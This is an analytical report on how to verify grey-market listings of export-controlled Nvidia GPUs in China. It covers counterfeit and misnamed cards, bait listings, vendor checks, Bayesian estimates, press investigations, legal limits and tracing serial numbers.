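In misnaming, the vendor lists a working Nvidia product under the name of a more valuable one, without altering the hardware. The simplest example is an RTX 5090 D listed without the "D". The data-centre equivalent would be an H800 offered as an H100, though documented cases are hard to find. A buyer of a single H800 might not notice the difference, because its slower links matter mainly when several chips work together. A count based on such listings would still have the right number of chips, but a possibly legal import would look like smuggling.

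### Whether data-centre GPUs are too hard to fake

In its 2024 article on the Wall Street Journal's investigation, Tom's Hardware argued that the smugglers' chips must be genuine because Nvidia's AI GPUs are "nearly impossible to refurbish or 'replicate' accurately".

For working hardware this is mostly right. A counterfeiter cannot make a chip that runs Nvidia's software at the speed of an H100, and a buyer who ran standard tests would soon notice a weaker one. If a customer has trained a large model on a machine, its chips are almost certainly real. The Journal also saw transaction records and customs filings and spoke to buyers, so its finding that the trade was real did not depend on the sellers' advertisements. The claim about refurbishing is weaker, since Gamers Nexus found repairers working in this trade.

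But a fake can sell even if it does not work. Somebody paid for the useless RTX 4090 with the plastic chip. A dead H100 card with a false marking could fool a similar buyer, perhaps more easily, because few individuals have a computer that can run one properly. The card version of the H100 has no display output and no fan of its own. Fake servers are less likely, because someone spending millions of yuan will usually want to see the machine running before paying the full price.

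Nvidia's chips are difficult to copy, which is a good reason to believe buyers who have tested theirs. It does not show that the distributors who advertised online had any, because a vendor can take a deposit and never deliver anything. An advertisement for a B300 server is no harder to write than one for a gaming card, and the deposit is hundreds of times larger.

### Bait prices, old posts and brokers

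Many misleading listings involve no theft. Some vendors post a price they do not intend to honour, or no real price at all, because they want buyers to call. *供货英伟达NVIDIA显卡H100* ("Supplying Nvidia H100 Graphics Cards"), a page from the Shenzhen company Chuanghongjia Technology, shows the price as ".00" per unit. It gives a telephone number and several paragraphs of Nvidia's marketing text, but no stock figure. The company may well be able to get H100s, but the page shows only that it wants enquiries from buyers. It can therefore be used to count possible vendors, but not chips.

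A low price alone does not prove that a listing is bait. In a case that a Beijing court publicised in September 2026, AI servers had to be sold at a discount after a buyer broke its contract. Zou and Liu (2026), in *买方违约致AI服务器折价变卖 法院判赔1640万元* ("Buyer's Default Forces Discount Sale of AI Servers"), report that the court awarded 16.4 million yuan in compensation. Those servers might have looked suspiciously cheap in an advertisement, even though they were real.

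Rental requests can also be misleading. Chinese suppliers doubted the two requests for 128 H100 servers in July 2026, with good reason. SMM reported that one of the supposed customers was already negotiating with a supplier in Inner Mongolia that had 64 such servers, and that the customer had been quoted 80,000 yuan. Someone who did not intend to rent could use such a request to learn a competitor's stock and price.

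A forum post that was accurate when it went up can still mislead, because it can stay online long after its price has lapsed. Dell's terms from November 2026 keep a quote open for 30 days and let the company raise the price even after accepting an order. Hewlett Packard Enterprise cut the quote period for some servers from 30 days to 14 in February and restored the 30 days for resellers in June, according to Yicai's *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则* ("Up to 45%: AI Server Prices Rise Even After Signing", 2026).

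Unofficial vendors have no reason to hold their prices for longer than 30 days, so a researcher could treat a post as out of date after that unless the vendor has renewed it. A B300 server offered at 7 million yuan in April 2026 and still online on 10 October would have appeared to cost about 40% of the going price by then. If the vendor had sold it in May and the new owner was now advertising it, a count of listings would also include the same machine twice.

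Brokers are the hardest group to classify, because a broker with no goods may still be able to get some. Zhou Zijie, the broker who went to Shenzhen in August, had heard that the city had 1,000 B300 servers in stock. After two months of searching, he had not completed a deal. Caijing reports that he was searching on behalf of a backer who was also a broker, and that many of the other newcomers had previously run restaurants or beauty salons, traded gold or mined bitcoin. They can post for free, and they earn a commission only if they find both the goods and a buyer.

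A civil case in Taiwan shows what can happen when a buyer accepts such an offer. In July 2023 a trading company called Zhiye ordered ten H100 cards for $235,000 from another trader that relied on its own supplier. Zhiye paid a 20% deposit and resold the cards to a third company before receiving them. In August the seller's agent wrote that the cards were in the United States awaiting air freight, and sent a photograph, dated 9 August, of packed boxes. The cards did not arrive by the September deadline, and the seller asked for another $10,000.

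The seller later refunded the deposit. In May 2024 the Taipei District Court ordered it to pay NT$48,000, about $1,500, to cover the penalty that Zhiye owed its own customer. The seller had argued that its quotation made the delivery date depend on its distributor, but the court found that the two sides had agreed on a date in their messages. The court treated the matter as late delivery and made no finding of fraud.

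### Escrow, deposits and reviews

The risk of fraud depends heavily on how the buyer pays. On Taobao and Xianyu, the payment service Alipay normally holds the buyer's money in escrow and pays the vendor when the buyer confirms receipt or a deadline passes. A thief who ships nothing must therefore get the buyer to confirm too early or to pay outside the platform. In the Hangzhou case, the order closed by itself soon after payment, though neither account explains how. The police advise buyers not to leave the platform for a private deal and not to trust shop links or QR codes from a vendor.

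Escrow is less useful against counterfeit or empty cards because the buyer has to discover the problem before confirming receipt, and few people open a new card to check the chip. Escrow also doesn't help with bait prices and old posts, since no payment is made.

Shops on the large sites usually also leave a deposit, which the platform can use to compensate buyers. This gives a vendor of gaming cards something to lose, but the deposit is small compared with the price of an AI server. For example, 50,000 yuan would cover one RTX 5090 but only about 0.3% of a B300 server at 17 million yuan.

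Good reviews offer some protection, but a vendor can earn them by selling cheap items honestly and then cheat on an expensive one. A top-rated seller on Amazon's marketplace advertised the RTX 5090 for $999, half its launch price, and sent 42 buyers fanny packs instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *$999 RTX 5090 GPU scam claims 42 victims*. MyDrivers' *捡漏还是跳坑？* ("Bargain or Trap?", 2026) recommends checking the seller's credit score and using payment methods that let the platform intervene, because AI can now generate convincing photographs and test videos. It also warns that "untested" often means the seller knows about a serious fault.

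Large server deals mostly happen outside these systems. The companies sign a contract and the buyer transfers a deposit, which was 20% in the Taiwanese H100 case and 30% in Maixinlin's. A demand for advance payment is not in itself a sign of fraud. Lenovo's finance chief told Yicai that some customers who once wanted 30 days to pay now offer the full price up front to be sure of getting their servers.

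In the CNAS search, invented offers are probably more common on Tieba, where buyers and sellers settle payment between themselves, than on Taobao and JD.com, which handle payments. Tieba vendors who offered servers and stated a quantity claimed about 1,200 GPUs on average, so one false post of that size would add as many GPUs to the total as 150 real eight-GPU servers. CNAS calls the stock data "patchy and likely unreliable".

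### Why there is no reliable rate of fake listings

Nobody has published a trustworthy figure for the share of listings that are false, partly because it is hard to decide which listings to count. Suppose that out of 100 listings, 10 are fraudulent, 15 are out of date, and 40 come from brokers who say they have stock but would have to find it. The rate is 10% if only fraud counts, 25% if outdated listings also count, and 65% if the brokers' listings count as well.

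Complaints can't be used to calculate a fraud rate either, because they cover only some frauds and no honest sales. A company that has lost a deposit on smuggled servers may be less willing to go to the police than someone cheated over a gaming card, since Caijing warns that people in the trade face legal risks in both China and the United States. Shopping sites settle most disputes privately. Most published cases of fake hardware come from repairers who make videos, including two from Brother Zhang, and a plastic chip interests viewers more than an ordinary sale does. Data-centre cases may therefore be scarce because such fraud is rare or because victims do not report it.

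The rate probably also rises when prices jump, as the Hangzhou police and several of the hardware sites suggest, so an estimate could be badly wrong after a few months.

Contacting vendors would help only if the researcher chose them at random and could determine whether each was genuine. If the Journal had found exactly 70 distributors and the 25 its reporters spoke to had all been genuine, anywhere from zero to 64% of the 70 could still have been false, because the other 45 might have differed from those willing to talk.

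Even a proper random sample would give only a rough estimate of the share of false listings unless it was large. If a researcher checked 30 listings from a large market and found 6 of them false, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 39%. In a collection of 132 listings, the size of the CNAS one, that interval would correspond to between about 10 and 51 false listings.

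## Checking whether a seller holds the goods

Before checking any listings, a researcher has to decide what would make one genuine. A customer may be equally happy with a vendor who holds ten servers and one who only has access to ten through an importer. The difference matters to someone counting chips in China, because the second vendor's servers may still be in Malaysia or may be the same ten that the first vendor is offering.

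A seller with access to chips can make a very large deal without holding any in stock. Liu reports in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* that an electrical appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, from a broker in Malaysia for $120 million. Epoch AI includes the 2,400 chips in its table of alleged smuggling and notes that the order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. A researcher who had visited the broker on the day the order came in would probably have found no servers there.

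American prosecutors describe a similar sequence in a Florida case. They allege that a sham property company in Tampa was a front for shipping Nvidia GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026). According to the indictment, the group found customers in China before ordering the chips (Fortune, 2025). Two shipments with 400 A100s allegedly got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted the next two, which included 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines fitted with H100s. If the allegations are true, the group had access to supply and a record of deliveries, but still failed on half of its shipments.

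The promised delivery time gives some idea of what a vendor has. In March 2025, traders told The Wall Street Journal that they could deliver dozens of H200 servers immediately, or up to hundreds in around a month, according to WorldECR (2025). This suggests that they or a neighbouring vendor had dozens in stock and that they would have to source the rest for larger orders. According to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip 'Blackwell' Distributed from China... Resold in Third Countries*, the Journal also spoke to a Shenzhen vendor who had taken an order for more than ten Blackwell servers in January and planned to deliver them in mid-March, about two months later.

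### Six checks, and how a vendor without goods can pass them

A written quote is the weakest check. Anyone can type a model number, a price and a delivery date onto company paper, and a broker can copy an owner's quote and add a margin. *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Ye, Kirton and Lin, 2023) reports that in 2023 Ivan Lau, co-founder of the Hong Kong start-up Pantheon Lab, was talking to two vendors who were quoting HK$150,000 (about $19,150) for an A100 card. Two vendors may quote the same price only because both asked the same supplier. A quote is more useful as a basis for follow-up questions. Someone who has the machine in front of them can within minutes give the exact part number, the amount of memory and the city where it is stored, while a broker usually has to ask someone else.

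A live video is somewhat better. The researcher asks the vendor to put a handwritten note beside the machine, with the date and a word chosen during the call, and then to film without a break from the note to the label, around the back and across the rest of the stock. This rules out old clips and pictures copied from other listings, but a friendly owner could still be filming on a broker's behalf, or the vendor could show one borrowed server and claim to have twenty. The machine could also be in Hong Kong. The video could even be AI-generated, though a long call with unexpected requests is harder to fake than a short clip.

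A researcher who visits the warehouse can count boxes, confirm the city and choose which box to open. But a seller can take visitors to a warehouse that belongs to somebody else, and logistics firms store goods for many customers in the same building. If an owner lets six brokers bring customers to see the same 20 servers, a researcher who visits with each broker could count those servers six times. Comparing the serial numbers seen on each visit would reveal the repeat counts.

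Nvidia spot-checks its customers to make sure they have not resold their machines to China. Merchants told the Journal that sellers got around these checks by stamping the identification numbers of restricted systems onto older hardware, according to CTech. If this fools Nvidia's own staff, it should also fool a visiting journalist who reads the number on the outside of a case.

A researcher who can turn the machine on can check which GPUs it contains. Nvidia's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, lists each GPU's model name, memory and serial number. A vendor can fake that list with altered firmware or a program that prints false output, so the researcher also needs to run a speed test with their own software. On the 16-bit matrix multiplications common in AI training, the server version of the H100 has a theoretical peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with 312 trillion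 for the A100 and 148 trillion for the H20. Real programs run well below the peak, but a GPU that sustains 600 trillion operations per second is too fast to be an A100 or H20.

Some pairs of chips compute equally fast, so telling them apart requires a different measurement. The H800 matches the H100 in computing speed, so the test has to measure the links between chips, which carry 400 gigabytes per second on the H800 and 900 on the H100. The H200 also computes as fast as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory, while the usual H100 has 80.

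A vendor with no hardware could still pass a careless version of the test by renting an H100 server from a foreign cloud company and showing its output on a local screen. The researcher should therefore be in the room, unplug the network cable and run the test again. Nvidia's data-centre chips from the H100 onwards also contain a secret key that allows a cryptographic check that they are genuine. That check normally involves contacting Nvidia's servers, so a grey-market vendor has good reason to refuse it. None of these tests shows who owns the chip, so a borrowed machine will pass them all.

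A contract or an invoice can cover hundreds of machines, far more than anyone could test in an afternoon. Its strength as evidence depends on whether the deal went through. A contract for future delivery may never be carried out, as happened with Maixinlin's. An invoice, a bank record and a signed delivery note for the same past sale are much stronger evidence, especially if they come from the buyer. The obvious way to cheat is to forge these documents. Anyone with the details of a Chinese VAT invoice can check that it is real on a website run by the tax authorities, but shell companies also issue real invoices for sales that never happened.

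Genuine documents can contain false statements too. In October 2024 the company Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, the shared boards that carry up to eight GPUs each, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. The Wire China reports from court documents that Lenovo's compliance team was told the GPUs were for an American user, when the actual buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The paperwork for that sale would have been good evidence that the hardware existed but useless for establishing where it was going.

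The strongest check is a completed delivery, followed by a test on the buyer's premises. An honest vendor may obtain the goods only after receiving an order, so a delivery proves access to supply but not that the vendor had stock when the listing went up. It also proves access only to the quantity delivered. A vendor may supply one working server to secure a deposit on fifty that it cannot deliver.

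Procurement records let researchers find deliveries without buying anything. From December 2024 to early March 2025, at least two universities, in Shenzhen and Wuhan, received six servers with restricted Hopper chips, according to contracts the Journal reviewed. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted chips in Chinese university procurement between July 2025 and January 2026. These quantities are tiny compared with the hundreds of servers that traders offer. The true number is probably higher, but nobody can tell by how much, because many other procurement documents have had the details removed, according to the Journal, as quoted by WorldECR.

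### A worked example with Bayes' rule

The following invented figures can be used to estimate how much a passed check should change a researcher's mind. Suppose that 40% of the vendors advertising a certain server have one. Suppose also that 90% of those who have one can supply a live video with the requested note, and that 20% of the others can too, by borrowing a machine or getting its owner to film.

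Out of 100 vendors, 40 hold a server, and 36 of them supply the video. Of the 60 who don't hold one, 12 supply it. So 48 vendors pass, and 36 of these hold a server, which is 75%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

P(stock held | video) = (0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75

The video raises the probability that the vendor has the server from 40% to 75%. This result depends heavily on how many vendors without the server could also pass the video check. The probability would be 92% if only 5% of them could, and 60% if 40% could.

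A refusal is harder to interpret. With the original figures, a vendor who fails to supply the video has only an 8% chance of holding a server (4 out of 52). But owners fear informers, and perhaps only half of those with stock would agree to film it. In that case, 20 of the 68 vendors who fail would hold a server, or 29%, and researchers who excluded every vendor without a video would miss half of those with stock.

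A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose that 80% of vendors with stock can arrange a warehouse visit, as can 10% of those without. If these rates are the same among vendors who passed the video check, a vendor who passes both checks has a 96% chance of holding the server. However, a broker whose supplier was willing to film can often arrange a visit too. If eight of the 12 brokers who passed the video check can do this, the probability is only 78%, barely higher than after the video alone.

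Most of the 12 vendors who pass without holding stock may be filming a real server that belongs to somebody else. If so, their videos are good evidence that restricted chips are present, but not of how many vendors have them.

### What five press investigations checked

Much of what the public knows about this trade comes from five investigations by newspapers and news agencies. Their reporters checked very different things, though later articles often cite the five together as proof that restricted chips are available in China.

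| Investigation | What reporters found | Strongest evidence | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, June 2023 | 10 vendors who said they could get A100s | A buyer who had received four cards | Total volume; whether any vendor held stock |
| The Wall Street Journal, July 2024 | More than 70 distributors, 25 of them contacted | Transaction records, customs filings and buyers | How many of the 25 had chips |
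| The New York Times, August 2024 | Nearly 100 shops, 11 of them interviewed | Procurement documents | Whether the largest reported deal took place |
| Financial Times, July 2025 | Over $1 billion of sales in three months | Sales contracts and company documents | Some individual sales, including the GB200s |
| The Washington Post, November 2026 | B300 servers on offer in Shenzhen | Price quotes | Whether the vendors had any servers |

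The Reuters vendors mostly described being able to get chips. Two of them, in the SEG Plaza tower in Shenzhen, told Ye and colleagues that they could provide small numbers of A100s at $20,000 each. Others said they picked up excess stock after Nvidia shipped large quantities to big American firms, or imported through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. Only one of the ten said it could get an H100. This makes the A100 claims slightly more credible, because vendors inventing supply could just as easily have claimed access to the more valuable H100.

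The best evidence in the Reuters article came from a customer. Vinci Chow, an economics lecturer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, said his department had bought four A100s from local vendors. He gave his name, he had no reason to advertise the trade, and his department had the cards. But the purchase was only four cards, and Reuters said it could not estimate overall volumes.

The Journal wrote that it "got in direct contact with" 25 of the distributors, and in its next sentence called them "verified sellers". Direct contact shows that a real person answers and is willing to discuss a sale. It doesn't show that the vendor has chips, although a reader could easily take "verified" to mean that. The claim that many received dozens of chips a month came from the vendors themselves, and most of them took preorders, which suggests they had access to chips rather than stock on hand. Semafor's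 *China’s underground AI chip market* (2024) describes the distributors more carefully, as advertising "what they say are Nvidia products".

*With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, a New York Times investigation by Swanson and Fu, shows how far a claim can exceed its proof. The largest deal it describes was a shipment of servers with more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. The business owner who described the deal showed the reporters photographs and a message in which he and his supplier arranged the delivery for $103 million. Both items came from the person making the claim, and neither is difficult to fake. They are stronger evidence than a bare statement, because someone inventing the deal would also have had to fabricate them, but no stronger than a live video.

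The same article's evidence about buyers, by contrast, comes from public records. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for the newspaper and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had purchased restricted Nvidia chips after October 2022. Swanson was later asked whether the chips on sale in Shenzhen were genuine. She did not mention any test, but said experts thought counterfeiting such advanced products at this scale would be very difficult, though some might be refurbished older chips (Marketplace's *Inside China’s “superchip” black market* (2024)). That is a reasonable argument about the market as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a particular vendor's chips are genuine.

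The Financial Times had the broadest documentary evidence. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* lists sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Several kinds of evidence that agree are much harder to forge than one, especially if they come from different parties. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* reports that vendors were offering testing services. Such an offer counts slightly in a vendor's favour, because it would be risky for a vendor with nothing to test, but it is much weaker evidence than a test that a reporter has watched.

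The most recent of the five has the weakest verification. In November 2026 Joshua Yang of The Washington Post visited Shenzhen, a trip Stan also describes, and found B300 servers for sale. Vendors quoted between $3 million and $3.4 million per server and wanted a deposit before they would show one. The newspaper did not authenticate any hardware. Honest owners and fraudsters both ask for deposits, so the demand barely helps an outsider judge whether a vendor has a server. The quotes show that vendors were still willing to discuss B300s with a stranger, but they don't show on their own that any of these vendors had one.

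In the first four investigations, the most persuasive evidence came from buyers and documents. Interviewing more vendors would have added little, because 50 vendors can all repeat the same rumour about the same shipment. A follow-up visit might have added more. Reuters reported that vendors it had met in June 2023 were gone by December, and when a vendor leaves that quickly, unhappy customers have nobody to complain to.

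### Nvidia's denial of diversion

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in Taipei on 17 May 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said the systems are too big to smuggle easily, since a Grace Blackwell cabinet weighs nearly two tons, and that Nvidia's customers know the rules and monitor themselves (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). Nvidia repeated the denial in almost the same words to the Financial Times that July, and added that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense because it supports only authorised products.

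The argument about size applies to the cabinet, but not to the suitcase-sized servers and single cards that make up most of the resellers' offerings. In the autumn of 2023, a Chinese student carried six Nvidia cards or modules from Singapore to China with his belongings, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the Journal's investigation. Large systems can also be shipped. The Hao Global baseboards went by ordinary courier from a Lenovo distribution centre in North Carolina to New York, and then by air to Singapore and Hong Kong.

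That shipment left North Carolina in November 2024, six months before Huang spoke. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in the case and believes, based on the plea deal, that they reached China. The case became public only after his statement, so he may not have known about it. But the New York Times had published its findings in August 2024, and the procurement contracts for the six university servers had been in the news since March 2025. Singapore was already investigating possible violations, as Droulers notes.

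Nvidia made a narrower, more defensible claim in April 2024, when Reuters asked about Chinese tenders for restricted chips. The company answered that the products had been widely available before the restrictions, and that the tenders did "not indicate that any of our partners violated the export control rules". The 11 sellers were little-known retailers, and Reuters could not determine whether they had used old stock. Nvidia's objection was fair for A100s, but not for any H100s or H200s delivered to universities in the winter of 2024–25. Those cannot have been old stock that was imported legally, so somebody must have diverted them after a legal sale, even if all of Nvidia's direct customers followed the rules.

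In the largest alleged case, which is still unproven, prosecutors say that $510 million of servers from the manufacturer Supermicro reached China in April and May 2025, around the time of Huang's remark. They charged the company's co-founder in March 2026, and he pleaded not guilty. Without that case, the confirmed quantities are 1,776 chips from Hao Global and a few dozen in universities. That is enough to refute the claim of "no evidence", but far too few to confirm estimates in the hundreds of thousands.

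### Legal and ethical limits

Buying a chip and testing it would show whether one seller holds the goods, but the purchase could be a crime. General Prohibition Ten of the US Export Administration Regulations forbids anyone to buy, order, finance, store, use, transport or service a controlled item while knowing that someone has exported it illegally or is about to. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability. The rule still applies when the item is outside the US, so it can apply to a British academic in Shenzhen as well as to an American one, and it has no exception for journalists. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

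The better researchers' evidence that a chip was smuggled, the clearer it is that they would be buying it knowingly. Paying a deposit could count as financing or ordering, and taking the chip home for analysis would be another export. Even a ten-minute speed test on the vendor's server might count as use, so a research team should ask a lawyer before running one. The Commerce Department can authorise dealings in illegally exported goods, but researchers who need the US government's permission will find it harder to present their work in China as independent. Asking for a quote, watching a video and walking round a warehouse are much safer under this rule because they involve no transaction.

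A researcher could in principle learn how the market works by buying an A100 that a Chinese company imported before the controls, since exporting it broke no rules. The vendor would have to show when the chip arrived.

Undercover contact raises problems even when no money changes hands. A researcher who poses as a customer has to lie, and may have to forge documents to pass the brokers' checks. Forgery can be an offence. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells reporters in its code of ethics to avoid undercover methods unless open ones will not yield information vital to the public. Universities usually require an ethics committee to approve research that deceives its subjects.

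Some vendors will talk to investigators who say who they are. Those who spoke to Ye and colleagues asked not to be named, so they evidently knew that they were talking to journalists, but they still described their prices and sources. Because these vendors are anonymous, nobody else can go back to them and check.

Pretending to be a customer can also distort the market the researcher is trying to measure. Suppose a research team asks three brokers for 20 H100 servers. Each broker passes the request to several groups, other brokers offer machines they hope to find, and within a day the request may have produced a dozen new posts. A second team collecting listings that week would record a jump in both demand and supply. Asking for one server causes less distortion than asking for 20, and makes it easier for the seller to agree to a video.

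Interviewing people who already own the chips, as the Gamers Nexus team did, avoids most of these difficulties. An owner can run the speed test while the researcher watches, and can show the invoice and the messages that led to the sale. Interviews are slow, however, and they over-represent satisfied customers who are willing to talk. Owners also take a risk by cooperating, so the researcher may have to leave out the serial numbers and purchase dates that would let others check the result.

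## Reading photographs, labels and serial numbers

A manufacturer can match a serial number to the company that first bought the machine, so owners of smuggled servers have good reason to keep the numbers private. Vendors have the same reason to crop or blur the labels in their pictures, which often show only boxes, racks or circuit boards. Such a photograph supports a listing if it helps establish which product the vendor is offering, where it is, how recent the picture is, or whether the vendor controls the goods, though few photographs establish more than one of these.

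### Clues in a picture

The product is usually the easiest thing to check. A photograph of an open server shows the board that its eight GPUs share, and the layout of that board differs between generations. Switch chips pass data between the GPUs. Nvidia's Hopper board has four of them at one end, and the B200 board has two in the middle.

Photographs are much less helpful for telling Hopper chips apart. The H100, H200, H800 and H20 all come as the same type of module under similar tall heatsinks, so what looks like an H200 server may contain H20s that Nvidia sold to China legally. The printed part number would identify the chip, but it is on a small label that a heatsink often hides. Similarly, an RTX 5090 gaming card and the legal RTX 5090 D can look identical apart from a letter on the box.

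Packaging is weaker evidence than the hardware. A maker's logo on a carton shows only that somebody has the carton. CNAS notes that smugglers told reporters they had disguised shipments as tea or toys, so a plain or wrongly labelled carton doesn't count against the vendor either. A shipping label is more useful if the tracking number is legible. The carrier's website may then show the origin, destination and dates, though often only for a few months after delivery.

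The background of a photograph can help show where it was taken. Signs in simplified Chinese suggest the mainland rather than Hong Kong or Taiwan, but Malaysia and Singapore, which lie on several known smuggling routes, also use simplified characters. Wall sockets are a better clue, because Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore use the British type with three rectangular pins and the mainland does not. Neither clue helps much inside a data centre, because the equipment and its plugs look similar everywhere.

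Researchers can often work out a date range for a photograph, because it can't be older than the product it shows or newer than the photograph's first appearance online. A handwritten note with a date narrows the range only if the researcher asked for the note, since a vendor can write any date. Possession is the hardest of the four to establish from a still image, and confirming it usually takes a live video or a visit.

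The December 2024 video of a businessman with 25 Supermicro servers is a good test of these clues. Anton Shilov, who covered it for Tom's Hardware, estimated that a complete H200 server cost more than $300,000, so the man was claiming to have at least $7.5 million of equipment. The first H200 systems reached customers in spring 2024, and a copy of the video appeared on X on 10 December, so it was filmed within a period of about eight months if the servers are what he said. Supermicro also sold very similar machines with H100s, so the only evidence for the GPU model and the total of 200 is the claim of the businessman, whom nobody has identified.

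Shilov begins his article cautiously, referring to an "alleged businessman" and chips that are "seemingly available". By the end he treats the servers as proof of "a perfectly working distribution system", although the man had, by his own account, bought only one batch of 25.

CNAS's wording changes in a similar way. Many of the 132 listings it found had photographs, which the summary of its paper describes as showing "supposedly smuggled goods". The main text calls them photos of "smuggled products". The summary's wording is better, because a picture of an H100 doesn't show how it got to China. A picture of the wrong board is enough to discredit an offer, but photographs are less useful for confirming one, because the seller may be using someone else's picture.

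### Image searches, metadata and AI-generated pictures

A reverse-image search looks for other copies of a picture online. If a vendor's photograph of its "Shenzhen warehouse" also appears in a Dutch company's advertisement from two years earlier, the picture no longer supports the listing. It makes sense to use Chinese search engines as well as Western ones, and to search several still frames from any video. Finding no match is little evidence that a picture is original, because cropping or mirroring it can defeat the search, and the search doesn't cover WeChat groups.

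Pictures also circulate for innocent reasons. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) carries a photograph of the kind of system that Bloomberg had traced to a Shanghai data centre. The caption identifies it as Nvidia's own product picture, but anyone who saw it without the caption could easily think it was taken in Shanghai.

Phones normally store the time, the camera model and sometimes the coordinates in the image file. Messaging apps and shopping sites generally strip this metadata when they compress an upload, so its absence is not suspicious. A vendor can preserve the metadata by sending the original file, but anyone can rewrite every field with free software.

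A sharp, detailed photograph with no matches online is no longer fair evidence that somebody photographed real hardware, as it was until a few years ago. Image generators can now produce a convincing server, a legible label and a handwritten note with any date. Looking for garbled lettering or the wrong number of fans catches only careless fakes. Google and some other AI companies put invisible watermarks in their generated images, and finding one shows that AI produced or altered the picture. Many generators don't add watermarks, so the absence of one isn't evidence that a picture is real.

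Comparing the details in a picture with records the vendor does not control is therefore more useful. A fake label with an invented serial number will probably fail a warranty check. A forger may pass the check by copying a number from a genuine photograph, but that takes some effort and leaves a second copy of the number for someone to find.

### Four kinds of identifier

Reports about smuggled chips often mention "serial numbers" without explaining which ones. At least four types of identifier can appear on or in a server, and who can look up an identifier depends on its type.

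| Identifier | What it identifies | Where to find it | Who can look it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part number | A type of product; every identical unit shares it | Card, module, box or invoice | Anyone, in catalogues and dealers' listings |
| Server serial number | One complete machine | Chassis, box and management software | Anyone can often check the model and warranty; the maker can find the buyer |
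| GPU serial number | One card or module | Label on the board; Nvidia's software | Nvidia and the company it sold the GPU to |
| GPU software identity | One GPU, with its model name and a unique code | Only on a running machine | The operator can read it; tracing it needs Nvidia's help |

The UUID, the unique code in the last row, does not match anything printed on the board, so a photograph of a label cannot show it. Nvidia's software also shows the printed serial number for data-centre GPUs, but usually not for gaming cards.

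A researcher with access to a running server can check whether its identifiers agree. The serial number on the chassis should match the one stored in the management controller, a small computer that lets staff operate the server remotely. The numbers on the GPU modules should match those shown in Nvidia's software. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a repair. A technician can rewrite some of the stored numbers, but making all the identifiers agree is much harder than replacing one sticker.

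Server makers run public warranty pages where owners can check their coverage. Entering a valid serial number typically shows the model and the warranty's end date. Some pages also show a shipping date or a country. The pages don't normally give the buyer's name, which is confidential business information.

Finding the buyer usually requires the server maker's sales records, because Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build them into servers. Those companies sell the servers on, sometimes through several distributors, and each company may know only its own customer. If Nvidia looks up a GPU's serial number, it finds the server maker. That company's production records should link the GPU to a chassis, and its sales records link the chassis to a first buyer. The first buyer holds the record of any resale, and a shell company created to smuggle servers is unlikely to share it.

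Unlike journalists, American investigators can demand these records from companies within their reach. CNAS lists the serial numbers of smuggled devices and the identities of the exporter and others involved among the details that would lead directly to enforcement. It proposed that the Commerce Department require notification of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. The department could then track a chip beyond its first sale, as long as the transfers were reported honestly.

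### A worked example: one label

In this invented example, a vendor on Tieba offers "H200 servers, in stock, Shenzhen" in November 2026, with a photograph of a label on the back of a chassis. The label shows the maker's name, the model XG-800, a serial number ending in 2914 and a production date of February 2025. A wall socket of the type used in mainland China is visible at the edge of the picture.

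| Step | Result | Can an outsider complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the model | The maker sells the XG-800 with either H200s or H20s | Yes |
| Enter the serial number on the warranty page | An XG-800 with three years of cover, ending in March 2028 | Yes |
| Search for copies of the picture and the number | None found | Partly, because private groups are closed |
| Work out the place | Probably mainland China | Partly |
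| Check that the label belongs to the machine | Unknown | Only with access to the server |
| Identify the GPUs | Unknown | Only with access or the maker's production records |
| Find the first buyer | Unknown | No, unless the maker discloses it |
| Trace the route from the first buyer to Shenzhen | Unknown | No |

An outsider can conclude that the maker built a server with this serial number in early 2025 and probably sold it around March, when the warranty seems to have begun. The photograph probably comes from mainland China, unless somebody edited or generated it.

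The label is evidence of much less than the vendor claims. It doesn't show which GPUs the machine contains, and the legal conclusion depends on them. If they are H20s, a Chinese company could have bought the machine legally before the US ban of April 2025. If they are H200s and the machine really is in Shenzhen, it was almost certainly diverted, because it left the maker before any H200 licences for China existed. The vendor also wrote "servers", but one label is evidence of one server at most.

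### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters learned more from a serial number in loan documents. The number belonged to a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet about two metres tall that contains 72 Blackwell GPUs and can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes. The Bloomberg article, republished in The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), reports that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the hardware as security for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. According to the documents, the cabinet was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang, the founder of the Singapore company Megaspeed.

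Stan (2026) describes in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* how the reporters ran the number through a public warranty database, which showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte cited company policy in declining to say who had first bought it, so the trace stopped there, as such traces usually do.

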